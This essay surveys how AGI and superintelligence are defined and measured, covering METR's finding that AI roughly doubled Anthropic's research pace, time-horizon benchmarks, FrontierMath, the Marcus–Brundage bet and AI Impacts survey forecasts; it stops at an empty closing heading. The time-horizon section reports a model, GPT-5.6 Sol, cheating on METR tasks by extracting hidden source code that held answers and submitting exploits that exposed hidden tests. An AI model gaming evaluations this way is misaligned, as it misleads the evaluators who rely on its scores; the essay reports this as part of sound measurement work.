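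Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls by at least a factor of four each year as hardware and algorithms improve. At a factor of four, if the first human-level AGI cost $1,000 an hour to run, it would cost about $1 an hour five years later (1,000 ÷ 4⁵). Even if AI never became more capable than the first AGI, the same budget could soon run far more copies of it.

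There are reasons to doubt this. The computer scientist Neil Lawrence, whom Genewein and colleagues cite, argues that people form deep abstractions because they communicate slowly. A machine that can transmit everything may never need such abstractions, and so may never learn to form them. The cost estimate may also be optimistic for the best systems, because more capable models could need much more computing power. Rivals such as hackers and the people defending against them might spend any savings on running more models.

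Progress might also stall. Genewein and colleagues accept that the current approach could reach its limits by the end of the decade, or that AGI could turn out to be a "normal technology", no more disruptive than the internet. But a stall exactly at human level would be a coincidence unless something limits machines to human ability. The most plausible limit is their training data, since a model that learns from human writing might only learn to do what humans do. Developers can get around this by letting a system learn from its own attempts. That worked for Go, where the rules determine who has won, but it is much harder for tasks like marriage counselling, where success has no such clear test.

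### Four routes upward

Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from AGI to ASI, which developers could pursue at the same time. The simplest is to scale up whatever produced the AGI. They estimate that "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) grows tenfold each year, a figure they get by multiplying yearly growth factors of 1.5 for hardware, 2.5 for investment and 3 for algorithms, then rounding down. Ten years at that rate would multiply effective compute by ten billion.

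Diminishing returns are the main obstacle on this route. If each tenfold increase in effective compute adds one step of ability, ten years adds only ten steps, but if ability grows in proportion to effective compute, it grows ten-billionfold, though it's unclear what that would mean. The investment trend also can't last indefinitely. If spending grows 2.5 times a year, a company that spends $1 billion this year would be spending about $9.5 trillion in ten years. If investment stopped growing, the other two factors would still multiply effective compute by about 4.5 a year.

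A new paradigm could make scaling less important, and LeCun hopes his models of how the world changes will do this. But nobody can plan when a breakthrough will happen. Most past gains in algorithmic efficiency came from many small improvements rather than from rare inventions such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

The third route combines many agents into a collective that can do what none of them could do alone. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI ran about 10,000 coordinated agents for 88 hours to produce a machine-checked proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Even if each agent-hour were worth an hour of an expert's work, the total of about 880,000 hours, or 440 working years, would be far below the 100,000 person-years in DeepMind's standard for ASI.

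Mathematics also suits large groups of agents well, because a computer can check a proof however many agents contributed to it. In most other work, someone has to work out which of 10,000 answers is right. Copies of the same system tend to make the same mistakes, so asking more of them may not help.

The last route is recursive improvement, the modern version of Good's intelligence explosion. AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI, which speeds up research further. If this kept raising the growth rate, progress could become faster than exponential. Genewein and colleagues expect something to slow such growth long before it became infinite, but they don't know when.

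The most obvious brake is whatever AI can't yet speed up. The computer scientist Gene Amdahl gave the rule in 1967 for computers, and it applies to any process with several steps:

Speed-up = 1 ÷ [(1 − *a*) + *a*/*s*]

Here *a* is the share of the original working time that AI takes over, and *s* is how many times faster AI does that work.

| Share that AI takes over | Speed-up if AI is 10 times as fast | Speed-up if AI takes no time at all |
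|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

Even an infinitely fast AI only doubles the pace of work if it does half of it. Thomas Kwa makes a similar argument in a forum post about Anthropic's coders. If researchers spend half their time on work other than coding, and all new code needs a matching amount of that other work, instant coding can at most double their output. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions. One reader reported that his company could now test product ideas faster but found good ones about as often as before.

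The formula also shows why companies are unlikely to stop at 90%: the more of the work AI already does, the more they gain by handing over the rest. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic found sessions with its model Claude spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input. Removing all of that waiting would make the sessions up to five times as fast, but it would also remove most of the points at which a person could object.

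Automating the researchers wouldn't remove every bottleneck, because experiments need computing power. Pistillo and colleagues cite an estimate by leading AI researchers that a company with all the world's most brilliant people but a hundredth of the computing power would probably make less progress than today's companies do.

### How much is AI speeding up AI research?

The best evidence so far comes from METR, whose researchers had access to Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks and published their findings on November 5, 2026. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models roughly twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. The true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, the speed-up was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to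 2.8.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though this estimate was very uncertain. On that estimate, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier rate.

Anthropic's earlier estimates were somewhat lower. Its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The card for a later model, Haiku 5.5, gave 1.7. METR's figure is higher than Haiku's because it includes models that Anthropic had not released, so the case for a doubling depends partly on models that outsiders can't test. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could still argue that the pace hadn't changed, apart from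 one jump.

Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning either, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would risk showing other companies how to go faster. That is a reasonable argument, but the public still has to rely on METR's judgment, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* mentions disagreements within METR's team.

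METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. The acceleration could therefore be smaller than it looks, but it could grow if AI takes over more of the research.

Anthropic employees reported a much larger effect in informal polls, where users of its best internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence because people answered with little thought. Under Amdahl's formula, 12 and 1.9 would be consistent if AI sped up only about half of the work that goes into a new model. Another possible explanation for the gap is that people are bad at estimating their own productivity. METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic in May for relying on a staff survey in an earlier risk report, partly because the sample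 was too small.

People still choose the broad direction of the research and decide whether to start an expensive training run or release a model. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from below 1% in February. "Leads" means that Claude completes most of a task from a general request while people supervise and approve the results. The speed-up of 2026 is therefore evidence about AI working as a very good assistant rather than building its successor alone.

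Whether that leads quickly to superintelligence depends more on how the speed-up changes than on its current size. Suppose ASI is ten years beyond human-level AGI at the old pace of research. If research stays twice as fast, the gap takes five years. If the pace doubles again each year, so that it is two, four and then eight times the old one, the gap takes two and a half years. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in this because it had changed its mind several times during the investigation.

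### Two milestones, two policies

Human-level AGI and superintelligence could be distinct achievements even if only a year or two separated them. A rocket passes the speed of sound about a minute after launch and reaches orbit a few minutes later, yet an aircraft that can break the sound barrier is still far from being able to reach orbit. The short interval would matter because it would leave little time after human-level AGI to agree on rules for superintelligence.

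A ban on superintelligence alone, as the Statement proposes, would be hard to enforce once human-level AGI existed. A company could make its system much more powerful by running more copies on faster computers and letting them share what they learn. It wouldn't necessarily have to train a new model, so an inspector who examined only new models might miss the change. Aguirre's lower limit leaves a wider safety margin, but it would also forbid extremely useful systems that might turn out to be safe.

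A policy that waits for human-level AGI could also come too late. A system might be superhuman at AI research but unable to remember yesterday's conversation. It wouldn't be AGI under the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, but it could still help build a superintelligence. METR's May review raised a similar problem with Anthropic's risk report, which had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. Marcus's advice to build specialised tools doesn't remove this danger, because a tool for designing better AI is also specialised.

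Companies and regulators can measure that acceleration without agreeing on what AGI is, but they still have to decide how much is too much. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic wrote in a November filing for its stock-market listing that it may soon meet its own threshold of "dramatically accelerated" progress due to AI. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by thezvi, thinks Anthropic has already met it.

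Even a perfectly enforced limit on superintelligence would not solve the problems of human-level AGI. A paralegal could still lose their job to a human-level system that does the same work for a dollar an hour.

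## Which capabilities count as progress under each definition?

Software that does a paralegal's work for a dollar an hour would be clear progress towards AGI as OpenAI's Charter defines it. It would be weaker evidence of efficient learning, because its developers might have trained it on millions of legal files. We would learn very little from it about superintelligence.

The table below rates how strongly each of seven kinds of achievement would suggest that a system is close to meeting each of five kinds of definition. The achievements are proving an open mathematical problem, finishing a month-long programming project, learning unfamiliar games as quickly as people do, reliably applying a correction given a week earlier, operating ordinary programs and websites, cooking a meal in a stranger's kitchen, and earning $100 billion a year. Each rating is a judgment and assumes that a single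 system has clearly succeeded.

| Definition | Research mathematics | Long software tasks | Unfamiliar games | Lasting memory | Computer use | Physical tasks | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid work (OpenAI's Charter) | Weak | Strong | Weak | Strong | Strong | Strong | Weak |
| Learning efficiency (Chollet) | Weak | Weak | Strong | Weak | Weak | Weak | None |
| Cognitive profile (Hendrycks and colleagues) | None | Weak | Weak | Strong | Weak | None | None |
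| Median human (Genewein and colleagues' AGI) | Weak | Weak | Weak | Strong | Strong | None | None |
| Superintelligence (Genewein and colleagues' ASI) | Strong | Weak | Weak | Weak | Weak | Weak | None |

"Strong" means that a system close to the definition would be much more likely to succeed than a system far from it. "None" means that success is practically no evidence that a system is close to the definition, though failure can still be evidence that it isn't. For example, a superintelligence should be able to fill in a web form, so a system that can't do it isn't superintelligent, but success tells us practically nothing because billions of people can do it too.

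Research mathematics gets a rating of "none" under the cognitive profile because Hendrycks and colleagues cap mathematics at 10% of their total score, and GPT-5 already earned the full 10%. A later model that proved open conjectures would score no higher in mathematics.

Physical tasks don't count as progress under the median-human definition, even those almost every adult can do, such as making a sandwich, because Genewein and colleagues count only cognitive tasks. In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Helen Toner points out that people used to define AGI as AI that can do everything a human can, but over a few years came to count only cognitive tasks. She considers that a huge difference. The line between cognitive and physical tasks is also blurry. An event planner could do most of the job from a laptop, but would probably do it worse without ever walking through the venue.

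Revenue is only weak evidence of progress, even under the definition based on paid work. A company could earn $100 billion by selling 400 million subscriptions at $250 a year to people who get some help from the system but still do their own jobs. This would show that customers find the system useful, but not that it outperforms them.

Completing a month-long software project is weak evidence of superintelligence because the project takes one expert about 170 hours, while DeepMind's standard is 200 million hours. A system that can do such projects might help build a superintelligence, which is a reason to expect one later, but that doesn't make the system itself nearly superintelligent.

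### A proof and a correction

AI recently helped settle a mathematical problem that had been unsolved for 87 years, according to the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* The episode uses the result to show how much AI can improve in a year. Suppose a system had proved such a result by itself.

Every mathematician who tried the problem had failed, so the system would have outdone several decades of work by a whole field, though only on one question. That is close to what Genewein and colleagues require of a superintelligence. Suppose we start out 1% confident that the system is close to superintelligence, and that such a system would have a 90% chance of finding the proof, while any other system would have a 5% chance. After the proof, our confidence should be (0.01 × 0.9) ÷ (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.05), or about 15%. The proof is strong evidence because it raises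 our confidence fifteenfold, but 15% is still low. The system might be brilliant only at mathematics, where a computer can check every attempt, and superintelligence requires brilliance in virtually all domains.

The proof is much weaker evidence about whether the system matches an ordinary adult. The median adult has proved no open conjectures, so a system can match her in this respect without proving any. We still don't know whether the system can follow a film or keep a promise. If a forgetful system is as likely to find the proof as one with an ordinary memory, then finding it shouldn't change our view of the system's memory.

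The proof is also weak evidence under the other two definitions that give it any weight. One is based on paid work, and few people earn their living by proving theorems. The other is Chollet's. A new proof requires some generalisation, but his formula divides by what a system knew beforehand, which here might include most of the published mathematics on the subject.

Suppose a user tells an office assistant on Monday to send one client's invoices to Leeds instead of London. The next Monday, without a reminder, it sends that client's invoice to Leeds and doesn't change where it sends other clients' invoices. It does the same with hundreds of other corrections over many months.

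Nearly any office worker can retain corrections, and AI systems have been bad at it. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* reports that in April 2026 Hassabis named memory and continuous learning among the problems researchers still had to solve. Memory also supports many other things ordinary adults do. Before Astra's release, Benjamin Todd wrote in *Do we already have AGI?* that nearly everyone was still better than AI at running projects longer than two days or so, such as getting a contractor to decorate a bathroom. A system that reliably retained corrections would no longer have one of the main weaknesses that separate AI from ordinary people and from most employees.

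An assistant that needs only one correction instead of fifty, and remembers it all week, would be almost no closer to superintelligence, since a well-kept diary can do part of the same job. Chollet's definition counts needing fewer corrections as progress, but his basic formula doesn't include how long the assistant remembers them.

### How long a task can AI finish?

METR's time horizon, which many people treat as the main measure of AI progress, comes mostly from software tasks. It is the length of task that a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where "length" means how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures it:

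1. METR assembles over a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained, and a program can score the result.
2. For most tasks, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt them as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people need one, two and four hours, the task counts as two hours long, because the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4 is 2.
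3. The model attempts each task six times, and METR checks the runs for cheating.
4. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's success from the length of a task, and finds the length at which the prediction is 50%.

The curve has roughly this form:

Chance of success = 1 ÷ [1 + (*t*/*h*)*ᵇ*]

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, and *b* controls how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of two hours and *b* = 1, the model has an 80% chance of success on a half-hour task and a 20% chance on an eight-hour one.

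A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long a model can work alone, and models usually finish these tasks several times faster than people do. A model with that horizon has an even chance of success on two-hour tasks overall, but not on each one. METR gives GPT-5 a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeds at about a third, always fails at another third, and has mixed results on the rest. Repeating a task doesn't lengthen it, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems still count as a one-hour task.

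The original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models in January with a new set of tasks. By METR's figures, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, with a horizon of "at least 16 hours", but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

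The reason is that the set has no tasks above a certain length. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) describes the original set as ranging from one second to 16 hours. Suppose a set has only five 16-hour tasks and nothing longer, *b* is 1, and we ignore results on shorter tasks. The formula gives a model that succeeds on three of the five a horizon of 24 hours. If the model succeeds on four, the horizon is 64 hours, and if it succeeds on all five, the formula gives no finite horizon. METR uses all the tasks at once, which makes the estimate steadier than this, but the estimate still depends on very few failures.

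Cheating is another difficulty. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, its trial submissions included exploits that revealed the hidden tests. Sol's measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such runs.

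METR has therefore widened what it tests. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five difficult tasks, including a contest to train a small language model on a limited budget and a test of reasoning about conceptual arguments. On November 20, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published a larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, says that the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some abilities were still improving exponentially. But METR's staff did not consider any of the model-designed evaluations useful, and the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

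In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that METR's chart greatly overstates what AI can do at work. He cites OpenAI's data on its own research tasks, where the length of task that AI could complete at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from METR's chart would predict. METR's measurements can still be accurate for its own tasks, because real work has vaguer goals and fewer automatic checks. METR warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can automate jobs. It compares its human testers to new hires who know nothing about the project, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

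A 16-hour horizon is strong evidence of progress towards the Charter's definition in software, but much weaker evidence for nursing or sales. It is a poor way to compare a model with the median human, who could not finish most of these tasks in any amount of time, and METR's professionals are already a higher standard. Under the cognitive profile, a 16-hour task tests planning and reasoning, but it need not test memory from one week to the next, because the model can keep its notes within a single run. For superintelligence, 16 hours is a low standard, because it is only two working days for one person.

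### What 97.6% on FrontierMath means

FrontierMath, a benchmark run by the research institute Epoch AI, tests mathematics directly. Its hardest level, Tier 4, contains research-level problems with definite answers that a program can check. In July 2025 the best model solved about 5% of them. Epoch later found errors in many FrontierMath problems and issued a corrected Tier 4 of 43 problems in June 2026. Astra solved all but one, scoring 97.6%. Epoch then declared the tier saturated, meaning that it can no longer distinguish Astra from a better system.

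This is impressive, but it is weaker evidence of approaching superintelligence than a proof of an open problem would be. Somebody had to know the answers to write the test, so every problem was within reach of at least one mathematician. But a single mathematician is unlikely to solve nearly all of them, because they come from many specialities. The score suggests that Astra can match many specialists at questions they know how to answer, but it doesn't show that Astra can outperform a whole field. Because a program checked only the final answers, the score also doesn't show whether the reasoning behind them would be valid as a proof.

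Under the other definitions, the rise from 5% to 97.6% counts as less progress than it seems. It adds nothing to the cognitive profile once a model has full marks for mathematics. Most adults would score zero on Tier 4, so comparing models with the median human isn't useful. Chollet would want to know how quickly any one model learned, but the rise shows how much AI companies improved their models in 14 months.

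### What Brockman and Huang claimed

At the September briefing, Brockman said that AGI was here for him personally. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) also quotes him as predicting that people will look back and say that AGI was created around this time, "and I think it might be about this model". He thought Astra's ability to operate a computer was particularly important.

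Brockman had come closer to defining AGI earlier in the year. R&D World reports that he felt "70 to 80% there" and expected AGI within a couple of years. He said it would still be jagged but could do almost any intellectual task that a person does with a computer. Astra's computer-use scores are the most relevant results under that standard. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, the AGI Society gives Astra 72.6%, and Journal du Net's *Code, bureautique, recherche* gives 73.5%. Astra's score for automating workflows is lower, at 41.4%. Neither source gives human scores, so we can't say how far Astra is from a person, but its scores are hard to reconcile with "almost any". Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5.5, which it released less than three weeks later, scored 81.8% on OSWorld 2.0.

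The Next Web (2026) noted that Huang dropped Brockman's hedge, and that he was describing a product he hadn't built. His company, Nvidia, did supply the chips. Fortune (2026) reports that Huang's post said OpenAI had trained Astra on 100,000 of them, after he deleted an earlier version that said 300,000. Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. Huang did, but that doesn't make the claim false. The bigger problem is that he didn't define AGI, so nobody can check the claim.

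The AGI Society tried to check both claims anyway. Its comparison, published on September 10, collects Astra's results and sets them against tests that researchers have proposed over the decades, from Turing's imitation game to Wozniak's coffee test. It points out that no test of AGI is generally accepted, and that nobody had tried Astra on some of the abilities people have proposed. Applied to Astra, the evidence table looks like this:

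| Definition | Most relevant result for Astra | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Paid work | About 73% on OSWorld 2.0, 41.4% on AutomationBench | A GDPval score, evidence on physical work |
| Learning efficiency | 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the harness | Knowledge of how much similar material it trained on |
| Cognitive profile | No published total | Scores for the ten abilities, above all memory |
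| Median human | Fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of game levels | Lasting memory, everyday tasks |
| Superintelligence | 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 | Work beyond a whole field, in virtually every domain |

Astra's case is strongest under the learning-efficiency definition. Its results don't show that it meets any of the other definitions, and there is hardly any evidence for judging it against the cognitive-profile definition.

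### Adding up the achievements of different systems

Days after Brockman's and Huang's statements, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for moving fluids always have smooth solutions. According to the AGI Society, a more capable internal model produced the proof, so it is weaker evidence of Astra's ability than many readers would naturally assume. Astra formalised and verified the proof, translating the argument into a language in which a computer can check each step. Mathematicians still had to scrutinise the result.

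The proof is evidence about what OpenAI can build, but only the formalisation is evidence about Astra. If we counted the achievements of separate systems together, AI would have been general long ago. Deep Blue could play chess, AlphaFold could predict protein structures and ChatGPT could write a cover letter, but none could do all three. The same caution applies to the AGI Society's own table, where the evidence in the row for Turing's test comes from earlier GPT models and is clearly marked as such.

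Pooling results from several systems is legitimate when they work together. For example, a company could sell a product that sends mathematics problems to one model and spreadsheet tasks to another. If testers evaluate the whole product, the score is the product's, and under a definition based on paid work, the number of models inside it doesn't matter.

### Ten tasks and a pass mark of eight

In his response to Huang, Marcus pointed to a bet he had made in December 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they list ten tasks, none of them physical, and agree that success at eight would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI. If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses.

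They describe four of the tasks as things one might expect ordinary adults to do, two as expert work, and four as the limit of what the best humans can do. The list appears to follow that order.

| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film and explain its plot; do the same for a new novel; write engaging obituaries without invented facts; learn almost any new video game within hours |
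| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code |
| The best humans | Write a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize; write a screenplay worthy of an Oscar; make a Nobel-calibre discovery; translate mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check |

A system that did everything expected of ordinary adults and experts would complete six of the bet's tasks and fail. To reach the required eight, it would also have to complete at least two of the last four. Even if one of those is translating proofs, the other has to be a book, a screenplay or a discovery of prize-winning quality. A person who did all eight would be famous. One reader of the bet similarly objected that the prize-winning tasks verge on superintelligence. Some of the "ordinary" tasks are demanding too, since Marcus and Brundage later specified that the obituaries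 should be up to the standard of *The New York Times*.

Passing the test would be excellent evidence of generality, but practically every human would fail it, so failure would be weak evidence against generality.

The rules are generous in other ways. A panel of judges decides, and a company may adapt a system to each task at a reasonable cost, around $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. But ten completely separate systems would not count, so the rules prevent most pooling of results from different systems.

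When Astra came out, Marcus wrote that as far as he knew no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks (the forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI* reproduces his comments). Astra seems closest on video games and proofs. ARC-AGI-3 tests quick learning of new games, but its small grids with at most seven kinds of action are much simpler than "almost any new video game". Formalising the Navier–Stokes argument looks like the proof task, but that task requires success on all 20 papers, drawn from different areas of mathematics. Neither result is a pass yet, though it would be surprising if both tasks were still out of reach at the end of 2027.

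### Experts who disagreed

Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age he was very confident that people would find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He was measuring Astra against all human cognitive abilities, and said that ARC-AGI-3 covers only a specific part of them. If he is right about the eight-year-old, Astra falls short of the median human in at least some respects, but it could still be an extremely efficient learner.

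Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney rejected the claim for a different reason. She said no definition or measurement of AGI is stable enough to support a judgment about Astra. That is true of the term on its own but less true of particular definitions, some of which are specific enough to apply. For example, graders could score Astra on the ten abilities listed by Hendrycks and colleagues, and the result would be informative even if other people preferred another list.

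The consultancy Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accepts the claim, using criteria the company published in August 2025. Under these criteria, AGI learns by itself, collaborates and builds its own software tools. Forrester gives Astra full credit for tools because it wrote new program libraries during ARC's games. Astra barely passes on learning because it loses what it learned when the run ends. Collaboration is its weakest point because current models can't adapt to a colleague's preferences over months.

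Forrester deserves credit for writing down its criteria in advance. But its general definition of AGI requires software that acts autonomously across domains, while its first stage only has to work "within a specific domain under close supervision", so a system can reach that stage without being general in the sense most people mean.

Evidence from the following weeks didn't settle the matter. In October Hassabis still spoke of AGI as something to come. In November *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced a benchmark of the most valuable professional work, including chip design, law, finance and biology, on which the best model scored only 12%. The benchmark deliberately excludes government, real estate and insurance in order to track where AI will earn the most. The low score shows that AI still fails at much of the hardest paid work, but the Charter's definition covers *most* paid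 work, much of which is easier.

### Did the goalposts move?

Forrester accuses AI's critics of moving the goalposts of AGI towards superintelligence. Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, offers an explanation that doesn't require anyone to have changed their definition. If AI had improved evenly, from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a human, it would have met all the popular definitions of AGI at about the same time, and the differences between them would hardly have mattered. Because its abilities are uneven, it may meet them years apart.

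If AI mastered research mathematics in 2026, lasting memory in 2029 and housework in 2035, someone whose definition of AGI requires only mathematics would announce it in 2026. Someone whose definition requires all three would wait until 2035, so the two would disagree for nine years about whether AGI had arrived.

Toner calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. In the early 2000s, when every AI system was narrow, the cloud was far away and the term gave a clear enough direction. She thinks AI is now inside the cloud, past some people's definitions and well short of others'. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, makes a similar comparison to a driver going from New York to the Midwest, a region with vague borders. When she sets out, "the Midwest" is specific enough for choosing a road. Once she is in Ohio, her passengers can agree about exactly where the car is and still argue about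 whether they have arrived.

Her explanation depends on AI staying jagged, and *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* gives several reasons why it might. Developers can train a model intensively where a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics and code, but a computer can't easily check whether a business strategy was good or a family's summer plans will work. Some jobs also depend on context that nobody can paste into a model. Toner describes a colleague who manages university grants by knowing which guidance is out of date and whom to ask for an exception. Other jobs involve opponents who try to make the system fail, and others require physical work. These reasons fit METR's November results, in which models kept improving at tasks with automatic checks but did badly at designing evaluations. Toner doesn't claim that the gaps are permanent, and she acknowledges that automated AI research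 might close them, as some people expect.

Definitions can give different answers about the same system, and people can also move the goalposts, so we have to look at individual cases. A fair test is whether someone changed a standard they had already stated. By that test, Forrester's complaint about Marcus is doubtful. Forrester says Marcus helped to develop one definition, the cognitive profile of Hendrycks and colleagues, and then shifted the debate to his own ten tasks. But the ten tasks date from 2024 and the profile from October 2025, so Marcus did not invent a harder test after Astra did well. He can fairly be criticised for using two standards that give different answers, and for citing the harder one.

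The bar for AGI has also been lowered. Dropping physical tasks, as Toner describes, made AGI considerably easier to reach; Gubrud's 1997 definition would have required a machine that could run a factory. Todd worries more about looser definitions than stricter ones. He argues that calling today's systems AGI is deflationary, because people who think AGI has arrived but see little change may conclude that it was never a big deal, and so be unprepared for much more capable systems.

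Huang is the clearest example of a changed standard. In March 2026 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him when AI would be able to start a technology company and build it to a value of $1 billion. "I think it's now. I think we've achieved AGI," Huang replied, according to Fortune (2026), adding that the company wouldn't have to stay that valuable. He also put the odds of 100,000 such AI agents building Nvidia at zero. If AGI already existed by that standard in March, it can't have arrived with Astra in September, unless Huang meant something else by the term the second time.

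## How much do AGI forecasts depend on the definition?

A forecaster who has Huang's March standard in mind will give a very different date from one who has OpenAI's Charter in mind, even if they agree about where AI is heading. Measuring this effect requires asking similar people the same kind of question under different definitions. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has done roughly that since 2016 in its surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI venues, and has found a very large effect.

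### One survey, two dates

*AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023. It asked some of them about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) and others about "full automation of labor". HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Full automation exists when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The survey told both groups to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore advantages that people have only because they are human, such as being accepted on a jury.

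*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Katja Grace and colleagues, 2024) reports a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047, but a 50% chance of full automation only by 2116. These dates are inconsistent. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation, and full automation should come no later than HLMI.

To get these dates, AI Impacts collects three pairs of a year and a probability from each respondent and fits a smooth curve through them. It then averages the curves and finds the year in which the average reaches 50%. Some respondents choose the years for given probabilities, and others choose the probabilities for given years. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) say that this kind of change in wording can move a date by 10 to 15 years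 under the same definition, which is a lot but much less than 69 years.

AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have had much the same opinions about AI, and something about the questions must have caused the gap. But the questions differed in more than the definition. Grace and colleagues say they don't know the cause, and they suggest several possibilities:

- Only the HLMI group was to assume that science would continue without major disruption.
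- The full-automation group first estimated when machines could do particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon. Thinking about hard cases may have made them more cautious.
- People may think of physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task".
- People may have forecast when employers would actually automate the jobs, despite the instructions.

Disruption is unlikely to explain all of it. Suppose HLMI has an 80% chance of arriving by 2115 if science continues undisturbed. To bring that down to 50%, the chance of a disruption severe enough to prevent it would have to be nearly 40% (1 − 0.5/0.8). The confusion with adoption is easier to believe, because Sarma and colleagues make the same mistake themselves when they say that full automation requires economic deployment. (Language models drafted most of their report, and RAND's researchers directed and checked it.)

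The gap appeared in the first survey and has persisted. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that in 2016 the group asked about full automation put the 50% date 122 years away. The latest results are from December 2024, but AI Impacts published them only in September 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey, gives 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for the automation of all occupations.

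| Survey | HLMI, 50% date | Full automation, 50% date | Gap | Wait for full automation ÷ wait for HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years | 2.7 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years | 3.7 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years | 3.9 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years | 4.1 |

Since 2022, the gap has shrunk in years only because both forecast dates have moved closer to the present. The wait for full automation is longer than ever relative to the wait for HLMI. According to Portfolio, the survey team still doesn't know why the gap is so large, though they think definitions and wording contribute.

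Only about 10% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted replied, and people at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less. These problems could make both dates wrong, but they can't easily explain the gap between them, since both groups of respondents come from the same pool.

AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* reanalyses the survey by combining forecasts for tasks and occupations, and recommends reporting a range instead of a median year. Its combined forecast gives a 20% chance of automating everything by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. A headline such as "experts expect AGI in 2047" leaves out this uncertainty and half of the survey.

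### The last few per cent

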